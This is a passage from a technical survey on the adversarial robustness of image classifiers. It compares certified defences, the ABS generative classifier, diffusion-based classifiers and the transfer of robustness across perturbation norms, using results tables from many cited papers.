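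A network's Lipschitz constant can also be limited under the L∞ norm. SortNet, by Zhang and colleagues, consists of units whose output never changes by more than the largest change in any of their inputs. An input change of ε can then lower the top logit by at most ε and raise its rival by at most ε, so a margin above 2ε is enough for a certificate. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, SortNet certified 40.39% of images, 4.6 points more than AD-CERT, with 54.84% clean accuracy. De Palma notes that generated training images improve this result further. At 2/255, SortNet certified only 56.94%, well behind the newer ReLU networks.

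### How the three kinds of certificate compare

Certified accuracies for different norms and radii cannot be ranked against each other. LipNeXt's 81.7% at an L2 radius of 36/255 is about twice SortNet's 40.39% at an L∞ budget of 8/255, but that L2 radius guarantees resistance only to L∞ perturbations of up to 0.65/255, less than one brightness step.

| | Interval training with a verifier | Randomized smoothing | Lipschitz-bounded networks |
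|---|---|---|---|
| Main norm | L∞ | L2 | L2, and L∞ for SortNet |
| Guarantee | Certain | Holds with stated confidence | Certain |
| Cost of a certificate | Up to 10 or 17 minutes per image in recent work | Often 10,000 or more runs of the base network | One run of the network |
| Restriction on the network | Must have tight bounds | Must be accurate on noisy images | Must use special layers |
| Example on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet | CIFAR-10, 2/255: 65.08% | ImageNet, L2 0.5: 71% | CIFAR-10, L2 36/255: 81.7% |

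The time limits for complete verifiers may be longer than necessary. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their selected networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and did not change the Pareto front. They argue that researchers should design networks that are quick to verify instead of raising certified accuracy with ever longer searches.

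### Weak bounds or weak training

At 8/255, SortNet has a certified accuracy of 40.39%, while the best adversarially trained network has a robust accuracy of 75.28%. The gap could arise because SortNet withstands many more attacks than anyone can prove, or because it is less robust than the adversarially trained network.

De Palma's teacher and student networks help separate the two because they share an architecture. The table lists them below the leading network on RobustBench.

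| CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Accuracy | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Leading RobustBench network, under AutoAttack | 75.28% | |
| Adversarially trained seven-layer teacher, under AutoAttack | 41.62% | 33.66 |
| Student trained for certification, under AutoAttack | 36.80% | 4.82 |
| The same student, certified | 35.52% | 1.28 |

A perfect verifier could raise the student's certified accuracy by at most 1.28 points, because AutoAttack fooled the student on all the other uncertified images. Weak bounds at test time therefore explain very little for this network. But the verifier certified none of the teacher's first 500 test images at 8/255, so nobody knows how much of the teacher's 41.62% is real robustness. Verification also matters more for the student at 2/255. The student scored 70.71% under AutoAttack and 64.60% certified, so a better verifier could add up to 6.11 points.

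By far the largest drop is between two adversarially trained networks, and it reflects the leading network's much greater size, larger training set and longer training. Scaling up certified training would not necessarily recover all of it, because the error of interval bounds grows with a network's depth, and training has to simplify a deep network heavily to keep the bounds useful. Weak bounds therefore indirectly cause some of the loss that appears to come from weak training.

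It is not yet known how much of the gap better designs could close. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at 8/255, and SortNet's lead there is consistent with this. LipNeXt shows that certified accuracy can grow with network size and generated data when the bounds stay tight at any depth, but so far only for L2 perturbations.

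## Testing a defence under norms it was not trained on

Researchers usually test a defence under the norm they designed it for. Schott and colleagues took Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which was trained only on L∞ perturbations, and attacked it under L2 and L0 as well. They found weaknesses that earlier tests had missed, and they proposed analysis by synthesis (ABS), a classifier that needs no adversarial training. They posted their results in May 2018 and presented them at ICLR in 2019.

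### Weaknesses of the L∞-trained network

Schott and colleagues ran many attacks on each test image and kept the smallest perturbation that changed the predicted label. The classifier's median adversarial distance is the median size of these perturbations over all test images, which is also the size at which accuracy falls to 50%. An image the classifier gets wrong without any attack counts as 0, and one on which every attack fails as infinity. For example, distances of 0, 0.9, 1.4, 2.2 and infinity have a median of 1.4.

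By this measure, the L∞-trained network was hardly better than an undefended one in L2, with a median of 1.4 compared with 1.1. It was worse in L0, where changing 4 pixels fooled it on half of the images, compared with 9 pixels for the undefended network. When attackers could change 12 pixels, its accuracy was 0%, compared with 19% for the undefended network. The thresholding filters that Mądry and colleagues found in the first layer probably contribute to this weakness. An L0 attacker can turn a background pixel fully white, well past any threshold, and the later layers may then treat it as part of the digit.

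Rounding every pixel to black or white is much simpler than adversarial training, but it reproduced only part of the L∞ robustness. Schott and colleagues trained an ordinary network on images rounded this way, and its median L∞ distance was 0.34, the same as the adversarially trained network's. At the standard budget of 0.3, however, its accuracy was 64%, compared with 88% for the adversarially trained network.

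They also started from random noise and adjusted it by gradient ascent until a network gave a chosen digit a probability of at least 0.9. Both the undefended and the adversarially trained network reached this probability on images with no recognizable digit.

The preprint's abstract described the defence as overfitting to the L∞ metric. The conference abstract instead describes it as less robust than undefended networks in L0 and "still highly susceptible" to L2 perturbations. The new wording fits the data better, because adversarial training did help somewhat in L2, raising accuracy from 8% to 35% at a budget of 1.5.

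### Why the original L2 test looked better

The quite good accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had reported for L2 perturbations as large as 4.5 came from tests with PGD, which depends on gradients. Schott and colleagues also used attacks that need only the predicted label:

- The **Boundary Attack** starts from a misclassified image far from the original. It takes small random steps that bring the image closer to the original, and keeps only those after which the label is still wrong.
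- The **Pointwise Attack**, which they introduced, turns random pixels black or white until the label changes. It then restores pixels one at a time wherever the label stays wrong, and stops when it cannot restore any more. Its aim is to change few pixels, but the result also has an L2 length.

The table gives the median L2 distance for each attack, followed by accuracy at a budget of 1.5.

| Attack | Undefended network | L∞-trained network |
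|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 1.4 / 48% | infinite / 96% |
| Repeated gradient steps | 1.1 / 13% | 4.8 / 88% |
| Transfer from another network | 1.1 / 14% | 3.7 / 94% |
| Pointwise Attack | 3.4 / 91% | 1.9 / 71% |
| Boundary Attack | 1.2 / 21% | 1.4 / 37% |
| Best of all L2 attacks | 1.1 / 8% | 1.4 / 35% |

Repeated gradient steps did slightly better than the Boundary Attack on the undefended network, but on the L∞-trained network they missed most of the perturbations that the Boundary Attack found.

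Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, traced the difference to the thresholding filters. Suppose a filter outputs zero for every pixel value up to 0.3. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 cannot get a black pixel past the threshold, so the zero gradient at that pixel does not weaken the attack. An L2 attacker with a budget of 1.5 can raise nine black pixels to 0.5 each, past the threshold, but the gradient at those pixels is still zero, so PGD gets no signal to raise them. The Boundary Attack starts from an image whose altered pixels have already crossed the threshold, so it only has to make the change smaller.

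The network therefore masks gradients under L2 but not under the norm it was trained on, which is why PGD could be misleading under L2 but sound under the training norm. Tramèr and Boneh trained their own L∞ network and tested it on 1,000 images. At an L2 budget of 2, its accuracy was 11.3%, compared with 8.5% for an undefended network. At an L1 budget of 10, the two networks were nearly equal, at 12.1% and 12.4% respectively.

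These results settle the dispute over L2, since a perturbation that changes the predicted label shows that the classifier is not robust on that image, no matter which attack found it. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) describes gradient-based attacks as fast but brittle, and attacks that use only a network's outputs as fairly reliable but slow.

Gradient masking can also make a training loss misleading. Tramèr and Boneh's L∞-trained network had a lower loss under gradient-based L2 attacks than a network they had trained on those attacks. But the L2-trained network was far more robust, with 71.8% accuracy at an L2 budget of 2 when they also tested it with attacks that don't use gradients.

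### How ABS classifies an image

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given an image. ABS learns what images of each digit look like and gets from there to a label by Bayes' rule:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$$

ABS models each digit with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image into only eight numbers, called a latent code, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. Training rewards accurate reconstructions and keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution.

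Classification works as follows:

1. Before seeing any test image, train ten autoencoders, each on the images of one digit.
2. For a new image, try 8,000 random codes with each decoder, and keep the code with the best score for each digit.
3. Improve each of these codes with 50 gradient steps.
4. Compare the ten scores and return the digit with the highest one.

Schott and colleagues use the encoders to train the decoders but not to compute the final scores, because an encoder is an ordinary neural network that an attacker could fool. If $G_c(z)$ is the image that the decoder for class $c$ produces from code $z$, the score is, up to a constant that is the same for every class,

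$$\ell_c(x) = \max_z \left[ -\frac{\|x - G_c(z)\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{\|z\|_2^2}{2} \right]$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstructions, with a weight set by σ, and the second penalizes unusual codes. To get a seven classified as a one, an attacker has to bring the image closer to something the decoder for ones can generate.

To turn scores into probabilities, ABS uses a softmax with a small constant η added for every class:

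$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\alpha \ell_y(x)} + \eta}{\sum_c \big(e^{\alpha \ell_c(x)} + \eta\big)}$$

Here α is a scaling factor, and η is 0.000039. If the exponentials for two classes are 0.01 and 0.0001, the first class gets about 99% of the probability. If both are a million times smaller, because neither decoder can produce anything like the image, an ordinary softmax would still give the first class 99%. The adjusted softmax gives each class almost exactly 50%. Adding η never changes which class ranks first, so it affects confidence but not accuracy. In the test that started from noise, ABS did not give confident labels to unrecognizable images. The same adjustment did not help ordinary networks.

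A second version, Binary ABS, rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the image. It also multiplies each class's score by a factor between 0.96 and 1.06, chosen to improve accuracy.

### A lower bound on robustness in L2

Because the scores depend on Euclidean distances, we can calculate how far an attacker must move an image. Let $r$ be the distance between the image and its best reconstruction by the correct class, and let $d$ be the smallest distance between the image and anything a wrong class's decoder can produce. The attacker adds a perturbation of L2 length ε.

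The correct class can keep its old code $z^*$, and its reconstruction is then at most $r + \varepsilon$ away from the altered image. The wrong class's best reconstruction is at least $d - \varepsilon$ away, and its penalty for an unusual code is at least zero. The correct class therefore stays ahead as long as

$$(r + \varepsilon)^2 + \sigma^2 \|z^*\|_2^2 < (d - \varepsilon)^2$$

The ε² terms cancel, which leaves

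$$\varepsilon < \frac{d - r}{2} - \frac{\sigma^2 \|z^*\|_2^2}{2(d + r)}$$

The guaranteed distance is the smallest value of the right-hand side over all wrong classes. If the correct class's reconstruction is 3 away and the nearest image from any other class is 5 away, the guarantee is at most 1, and the penalty on the code lowers it somewhat.

This argument assumes that the search finds the global minimum of the distance for every class. If a wrong class has a better reconstruction that the search missed, the true $d$ is smaller and the calculated guarantee is too large. Schott and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because the codes have few dimensions and the search begins with thousands of samples. But they have not proved it, so their bound is an estimate, unlike certificates from interval bounds.

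The average bound over the test images was 0.690 for ABS and 0.601 for Binary ABS, and it varied little between repeated searches. An earlier method by Hein and Andriushchenko guaranteed 0.48 on average at the same clean accuracy. The L∞ bound has no closed form, but a numerical search gave a median of 0.06, only a fifth of the usual MNIST budget.

### Results under three norms

The table gives the preprint's results for all six classifiers under the most successful attack on each image. Each entry shows the median distance, then the accuracy at a fixed budget. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives an image the label of the most similar training image.

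| Classifier | Clean | L2, budget 1.5 | L∞, budget 0.3 | L0, budget 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 99.1% | 1.1 / 8% | 0.08 / 0% | 9 / 19% |
| Undefended network, rounded pixels | 98.5% | 0.9 / 3% | 0.34 / 64% | 11 / 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 1.5 / 53% | 0.19 / 22% | 10 / 34% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 1.4 / 35% | 0.34 / 88% | 4 / 0% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 1.3 / 39% | 0.44 / 77% | 36 / 82% |
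| ABS | 99.0% | 2.3 / 80% | 0.23 / 8% | 22 / 78% |

ABS was by far the most robust model under L2, and both versions of ABS were far more robust than the other models under L0. Even the nearest-neighbour classifier was more robust under L2 than the L∞-trained network.

The approach needs two different classifiers to support the abstract's claim that it is the state of the art for all three norms. ABS is weak in L∞ and Binary ABS is weak in L2, so, as Tramèr and Boneh note, each model is highly robust in only one of these two norms.

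Geometry explains much of this. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so changing every one by 0.3 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 8.4, well beyond the distances that ABS can withstand. Rounding protects Binary ABS from such changes, because a black pixel raised to 0.3 goes back to 0. But it also lets some L2 attacks succeed with smaller perturbations, because an attacker only has to raise a black pixel to 0.5 for it to round to 1. Nine such changes have an L2 length of 1.5 before rounding and 3 after it. Schott and colleagues used this in their tests by moving altered pixels back to exactly 0.5 wherever they could.

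Under L∞ attacks, the ranking depends on the measure used. At a budget of 0.3, Mądry and colleagues' L∞-trained network has 88% accuracy and Binary ABS has 77%. But Binary ABS has the larger median distance. Its accuracy stays above 50% up to a budget of 0.44, while the L∞-trained network's accuracy is below 50% at 0.35.

Schott and colleagues call the lead at 0.3 an artifact of the threshold. That seems too strong, since Mądry and colleagues stated 0.3 as the limit in their threat model, and their network is more robust within it. Someone who doesn't know in advance how large the attacker's perturbations can be has more reason to prefer Binary ABS.

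### How strong the evidence for ABS is

ABS searches over codes at test time, which Athalye and colleagues identified as one cause of gradient masking. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that this may give ABS an unfair advantage. To try to offset it, they estimated gradients numerically, by changing pixels slightly and measuring the effect on the output, and used the estimates in standard gradient attacks. They also ran the attacks that need only labels, and transferred perturbations from other networks.

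They designed one more attack, Latent Descent, specifically for ABS. It finds the most likely wrong class, moves the image 1% of the way toward that class's reconstruction, and repeats this until the label changes. It then searches along the line back to the original image for the smallest perturbation that still changes the label.

In L2, the median distances for ABS were 2.4 under the best attack with estimated gradients, 2.6 under the Boundary Attack and 2.7 under Latent Descent. Taking the smallest distance found for each image lowered the median only to 2.3. Such different attacks roughly agree, which is reassuring, but a better one could still exist. The lower bound doesn't rely on attacks, but its average of 0.69 is less than a third of that median, so most of the measured robustness is supported only by attack results.

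The L2 comparison also omits an important competitor, a network adversarially trained for L2. Tramèr and Boneh trained one that scored 71.8% at a budget of 2. ABS scored 80% at 1.5 and 50% at 2.3, so its accuracy at 2 must lie between those values. Adversarial training for L2 may therefore match ABS in that norm, although neither classifier does well in L∞ at 0.3, where the L2-trained network scored 0.4%.

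MNIST is also an unusually favourable dataset, because rounding its pixels removes little information and eight numbers can describe a handwritten digit fairly well. When Schott and colleagues tried ABS on CIFAR-10, it classified only 54% of unaltered images correctly. They also note that using one autoencoder per class does not scale efficiently to more classes. Even with ten digits, the search starts from 80,000 codes for each image.

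### Later generative classifiers

*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) introduced deep Bayes, which also combines a generative model of each class with Bayes' rule. For CIFAR-10, it modelled visual features from an ordinary network instead of pixels. The paper's tests suggested that deep Bayes was more robust than ordinary networks, but Tramèr and colleagues later defeated this classifier, whose scores were noisy and randomly sampled.

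Modelling the images is not enough to make a classifier robust. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested three later generative classifiers on CIFAR-10 photographs. SBGC computes the likelihood of an image under each class with a score-based model, a close relative of diffusion models. HybViT trains one transformer both to generate images and to classify them, and JEM assigns a joint score to an image and a label. Their clean accuracies were between 92% and 96%, but under L∞ attacks at 8/255, SBGC and HybViT fell to 0% and JEM to 8.2%.

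Chen and colleagues built a classifier from a diffusion model that can take a class label as an additional input. They add noise $n$ to the image and ask the model to predict that noise under the assumption that the image belongs to class $y$. The average prediction error over many noise levels $t$ is

$$E_y = \mathbb{E}_{n,t}\Big[ w_t \,\big\| \hat n(x_t, t, y) - n \big\|_2^2 \Big]$$

where $x_t$ is the noisy image, $\hat n$ is the model's prediction and $w_t$ is a weight. The classifier picks the class with the smallest error, because an image of a dog is easiest to denoise when the model assumes it is a dog. The error gives an approximate upper limit on minus the log-likelihood, so it plays the same role as the reconstruction score in ABS.

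This diffusion classifier alone reached 35.94% in L∞. Chen and colleagues improved it with a step they call likelihood maximization. Before classifying an image, they change it to make it more probable under the diffusion model, without assuming any class. They do this in five gradient steps and change each pixel value by at most 8/255. The table gives their results on 512 CIFAR-10 test images. The spatial attack slightly shifts parts of the image instead of changing pixel values directly.

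| Classifier | Clean | L∞ 8/255 | L2 0.5 | Spatial attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, adversarially trained for L∞ | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 2.93% |
| Wang, adversarially trained for L2 | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% | 5.08% |
| JEM | 92.90% | 8.20% | 26.37% | 0.05% |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 93.55% |
| Likelihood maximization, then a separate network | 87.89% | 71.68% | 75.00% | 87.50% |
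| Likelihood maximization, then the diffusion classifier | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 89.45% |

Unlike ABS, the full method does well in both L∞ and L2. Its lead over adversarial training in L∞ is about 24 of the 512 images, and adversarial training has since caught up. The leading network on RobustBench scores 75.28% on all 10,000 test images and has higher clean accuracy.

Most of the gain in L∞ seems to come from changing the image first, since doing this in front of a separate network also gave 71.68%. This part of the defence is also the hardest to attack properly. Computing exact gradients through all five of its steps requires too much memory, so Chen and colleagues ignored it when computing gradients, as Athalye and colleagues had done for defences that return nearly the same image. With one step instead of five, Chen and colleagues could compare both methods. Exact gradients lowered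 accuracy to 69.53% and the approximation to 69.92%. This suggests that the approximation is adequate, but they could not check this for the five-step version they recommend.

The method also depends more on the threat model than Chen and colleagues suggest, because they chose the limit of 8/255 on the changes by testing different values against L∞ attacks of exactly that size. The spatial results also need caution. The attack did not cause the plain diffusion classifier to misclassify any image it had classified correctly, so it may be a poor attack on this kind of model.

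Chen and colleagues also show that an ideal diffusion classifier would be 100% robust on their test. But this model is fitted to the test images as well as the training images, each with its correct label. It classifies an image by its distance from these stored examples, so its perfect robustness to small changes is unsurprising and is only weak evidence of robustness on images it was not fitted to.

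Purification, a related defence, uses a diffusion model to remove perturbations before passing the image to an ordinary classifier. DiffPure, the best-known version, had a reported accuracy of 71.29% under L∞ attacks, but Chen and colleagues reduced this to 44.53% by using exact gradients and a suitable step size. They observed that the diffusion model never turned the image into one of another class but left enough of the perturbation to fool the classifier. In 2018, Schott and colleagues had similarly objected that defences that project an image onto a learned set of natural images leave the classifier that follows as vulnerable as before.

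*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) uses less compute by training a small classifier on a diffusion model's internal features. It reports meaningful robustness, though less than adversarial training achieves. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy dropped substantially when the attack averaged over the random noise the method adds.

### Certificates for diffusion classifiers

Proofs can resolve some of the doubt about masked gradients. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* that a diffusion classifier has a bounded Lipschitz constant, because its score averages over Gaussian noise. The resulting guarantee applies to the classifier without likelihood maximization. It is weak, since the certified L2 radius can never exceed 0.39 and averaged 0.156 in their tests.

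They obtained much larger radii with randomized smoothing, which required a diffusion classifier that can label very noisy images. Using one existing diffusion model and no additional data, they reached 91.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and these certified accuracies:

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.2% |
| 0.5 | 70.7% |
| 0.75 | 54.5% |

For comparison, LipNeXt certified 55.8% at a radius of about 0.42, but without random sampling. An L2 radius of 0.5 covers L∞ perturbations of only about 2.3/255, so attacks are still the only evidence for the 75.67% that the earlier diffusion method scored in L∞ at 8/255.

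Computation remains the main practical obstacle. A standard diffusion classifier runs the model for every class at many noise levels, so it needs a hundred times as many runs per image on ImageNet (1,000 classes) as on CIFAR-10 (ten classes). Chen and colleagues reduced the number of runs in 2023 by changing the model's last layer to predict the noise for all classes at once. In 2024, they used the same noise for all classes and ruled out unlikely classes early, which cut computation about 10-fold on CIFAR-10 and 1,000-fold on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues still considered diffusion classifiers too computationally demanding in 2026 for practical use or a full evaluation on ImageNet.

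## Experiments on whether robustness carries over to other perturbations

Schott and colleagues found that one MNIST defence gave little protection against perturbations outside the norm it was designed for. In later experiments, researchers trained many more networks, mostly to classify photographs, each on one kind of perturbation, and tested them on others.

Accuracy under a new attack means little by itself, because any network does well if the test budget is small enough. Two comparisons help. One is an undefended network under the same attack, and the other is a matched network, meaning one trained on that attack. If $A$ is accuracy under the new attack, the share of the possible gain that carries over is

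$$\frac{A_{\text{trained on something else}} - A_{\text{undefended}}}{A_{\text{matched}} - A_{\text{undefended}}}$$

If the undefended network scores 10%, the matched network 70%, and a network trained on another perturbation 40%, half of the gain carries over. A negative share means that training on the other perturbation lowered the score.

### From one norm to another

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained ResNet-50 networks on full-size photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They used five kinds of attack at six or seven budgets each, 32 combinations in all. Three of the attacks limit the perturbation's L∞, L2 or L1 norm. The JPEG attack converts the image to the frequency components used in JPEG compression and limits how much any one of them can change. The elastic attack moves each pixel a short distance, with neighbouring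 pixels moving in similar directions, so the picture looks slightly warped.

Robustness from training on elastic attacks carried over poorly to other attacks. Networks trained this way were more accurate under elastic attacks than under any other kind. When Kang and colleagues trained on the larger elastic budgets, accuracy rose under large elastic attacks but fell under all four other kinds.

L2 training carried over better than L∞ training. It gave slightly lower accuracy under L∞ attacks and higher accuracy under everything else. The L2 budgets were not unusually large. The smallest in this comparison is 300/255, which is less than the L2 length (388/255) of a perturbation that changes all 150,528 values by 1/255, the smallest L∞ budget.

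Kang and colleagues also showed that the choice of budgets can distort such a study. They set each range so that training at its lower end hardly affected clean accuracy, while attacks at its upper end did serious damage or made the picture confusing to people. When they deliberately chose ranges of unequal strength, the L1 and elastic attacks seemed stronger than in the full results. The study is limited because every attack aimed at one randomly chosen wrong class. That is harder than causing any error, so the networks would probably do worse under untargeted attacks.

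Tramèr and Boneh found a similar asymmetry on CIFAR-10, using untargeted attacks with an L∞ budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of 2000/255 (about 7.8). Their L1-trained network scored 53.4% under L∞ attacks, against 71.0% for the L∞-trained network. The L∞-trained network scored only 16.4% under L1 attacks, against 66.2% for the L1-trained network. Little of the transfer from L1 to L∞ is guaranteed by geometry, since the L1 budget covers all L∞ perturbations only up to 0.65/255.

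L∞ training protects even less against attacks that change a few pixels completely. These attacks are hard to run well because the gradient poorly predicts the effect of a change as large as turning a pixel from black to white. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduces an attack that uses the gradient to choose which altered pixels to try swapping for others, but keeps a swap only if it improves the loss. The table combines this attack with three earlier ones and counts an image as robust only if it withstands all four. The attacker may change 20 of the 1,024 pixels to any colour.

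| CIFAR-10 network | Trained on | Accuracy, 20 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| PreAct ResNet-18 | Clean images | at most 0.1% |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | L∞ | 3.8% |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | L2 | 6.4% |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | Few-pixel attacks, TRADES loss | 56.3% |
| WRN-28-10 | L∞ | 2.6% |
| WRN-28-10 | L2 | 6.2% |

The undefended network's accuracy had already fallen to 0.1% with 10 pixels changed. The 56.3% figure is less reliable than the others because gradient-based attacks alone left that network's accuracy above 80%, a sign of gradient masking, and the new attack fooled it on many images that the older attacks had missed.

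On ImageNet, L∞ training made almost no difference to a ResNet-50 when the attacker could change 20 of about 50,000 pixels. The undefended network scored 15.0%, and two L∞-trained networks scored 16.9% and 14.8%. With 50 pixels, the undefended network scored 2.0% and both L∞-trained networks scored 6.1%. An L∞-trained transformer, XCiT-S12, did much better, scoring 42.9% with 20 pixels and 23.4% with 50. There is no undefended version for comparison, however, so its architecture could be the reason.

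Results are more favourable for L1 attacks with a small budget. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested several CIFAR-10 networks at an L1 budget of 4. They report how often attacks succeeded on images the network had classified correctly, and the table converts the more successful attack's rate into accuracy on all test images.

| CIFAR-10 network | Trained on | Clean | L1, budget 4 |
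|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Clean images | 95.0% | 3.8% |
| XCiT-S12 | L∞ | 90.1% | 64.4% |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | L∞, L2 and L1 together | 81.7% | 71.3% |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | L1 | 87.1% | 79.5% |

The attack defeats the undefended network almost completely, so the 64.4% reflects real resistance. But this budget is only about half the one Tramèr and Boneh used, at which their L∞-trained network scored 16.4%. The CIFAR-10 version of XCiT-S12 also fell to 7.4% in the few-pixel tests, where changes to 20 pixels can reach a total L1 size of 60. So L∞ training seems to help against concentrated changes only when they are small.

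### Training for several norms at once

The obvious remedy is to train on every kind of perturbation one expects. Tramèr and Boneh tried two versions, both of which attack each training image once under every norm. The average strategy trains on all the resulting images, while the maximum strategy trains only on the one with the highest loss. The last column of the table gives accuracy when the attacker can choose the norm separately for each image.

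| CIFAR-10, trained on | Clean | L∞ 4/255 | L1 7.8 | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, average | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, maximum | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

The maximum strategy hardly lowers clean accuracy compared with training on one norm, but its accuracy is 5.3 points lower under L∞ and 3.7 points lower under L1 than that of the specialized networks. If one network could match both specialized networks, and their errors fell on the same images, it would score 66.2% in the last column. Both joint networks classified all their attacked training images correctly, so they could fit the two kinds of perturbation together, and the drop in accuracy appeared only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorized more because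 they could not learn features robust to both attacks.

Joint training worked less well on MNIST:

| MNIST, trained on | Clean | L∞ 0.3 | L1 10 | L2 2 | Any |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All, average | 97.3% | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| All, maximum | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

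Here the joint networks score 14 to 25 points lower in each norm than the specialists, partly because they also learned thresholding filters, which masked gradients and so weakened the L1 and L2 attacks used in training.

Both strategies also need a separate attack for every norm, so training against three norms takes about three times as long as training against one. L1 training needed a new attack because the steepest L1 step changes only the value with the largest gradient, which is very slow for an image with thousands of values. Tramèr and Boneh's attack changes a small percentage of the values at each step.

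Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, argued that separate attacks are shortsighted, because each one searches only its own allowed set. Their multi steepest descent method builds a single perturbation instead. At every step it does the following:

1. From the current perturbation, compute the steepest step for each norm.
2. Project each result back into the allowed set for its norm.
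3. Keep the result with the highest loss and continue from there.

Suppose three pixel values have gradients of 4, 3 and 0. A step of size α is (α, α, 0) in L∞, (0.8α, 0.6α, 0) in L2 and (α, 0, 0) in L1. Because α is set separately for each norm, any of the three steps may raise the loss most, and which one does can change from one iteration to the next.

On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.03 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1, the method reached 47.0% accuracy when the attacker could choose any of the three norms, compared with 40.6% for the best of the simpler strategies. On MNIST, with the budgets in the table above, Maini and colleagues report 58.4% for the method and 42.1% for the best simpler strategy. Tramèr and Boneh had measured 52.4% for their own MNIST network on 1,000 images, so the size of the MNIST gain depends on how one trains and attacks the older method.

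This method can considerably reduce accuracy on clean images. In Shirian and colleagues' tests, the network trained with it on all three norms misclassified 18.3% of clean images, compared with 5.0% for their undefended ResNet-18. It was also 8 points less accurate at an L1 budget of 4 than the network trained for L1 alone. To avoid training from scratch, Croce and Hein proposed in 2022 to fine-tune classifiers that were already robust.

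### Changes that no norm describes

There is no obvious reason for norm-bounded training to help against small rotations. Tramèr and Boneh tested this with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the worst-case rotation and shift was 5.9% for the undefended network, about 9% for the L∞-trained network, and about 83% for a network trained on rotations and shifts. The network trained on rotations and shifts had 0% accuracy under L∞ attacks. Chen and colleagues' spatial attack was similarly damaging to a much stronger L∞-trained network.

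Training on both L∞ perturbations and rotations worked fairly well. With the maximum strategy, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 65.7% when the attacker could choose either kind, against a ceiling of 71.0%. But robustness to each kind separately did not ensure robustness to combinations of the two. Attacks that combined them, for example by using half the allowed rotation and half the allowed L∞ perturbation, reduced accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Combining L∞ and L1 perturbations did much less additional harm, lowering CIFAR-10 accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%.

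Other researchers have looked for broader definitions of an allowed change. Shirian and colleagues list alternatives to norms that include learned measures of how different two images look, which Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi used in 2021, and the unforeseen distortions that Kaufmann and colleagues studied.

A generative model can also supply the changes. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, used StyleGAN, a network that generates realistic faces from a code. Some parts of the code control coarse features such as pose, and others control fine ones such as the colour scheme. For a task like detecting smiles, they treat the fine part as irrelevant to the label. If $z_\parallel$ is the part of the code that matters, $z_\perp$ the part that does not, and $\text{dec}$ the network that turns a code into an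 image, training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\tilde z_\perp} L\big(\theta, \text{dec}(z_\parallel, \tilde z_\perp), y\big)\right]$$

The attack keeps $z_\parallel$ fixed and uses projected gradient steps to search for the $\tilde z_\perp$ that raises the loss most. In effect, it gives one person's face the colouring or make-up of another. The label stays the same because $z_\parallel$ is the part of the code that determines it.

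This is adversarial training with a different set of allowed perturbations, which can be much larger than any norm budget would permit. The method reduced the smile detector's error rate by 21% in relative terms. Gowal and colleagues conclude that robustness need not lower accuracy when the perturbations are realistic. That conclusion depends on a generator whose code separates the features that determine the label from those that don't. They acknowledge that such a separation is rarely available. If a fine-scale change altered the smile itself, the training image would have the wrong label.

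Purification, which cleans an image before classifying it, does not require choosing a perturbation in advance. In *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation*, Lin, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) shrink the image by averaging neighbouring pixels, which partly cancels the perturbation. They then fit a compressed description to the small version and enlarge it in stages, penalising differences from the coarser version. The method needs no training data. They report a 26.45% improvement over adversarial training in average robust accuracy across norms.

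This gain warrants caution because the method runs an optimization loop for every image, which may mask gradients. Lin and colleagues consider it an advantage that the method is hard to break with existing attacks.

### A comparison of 1,440 fine-tuned networks

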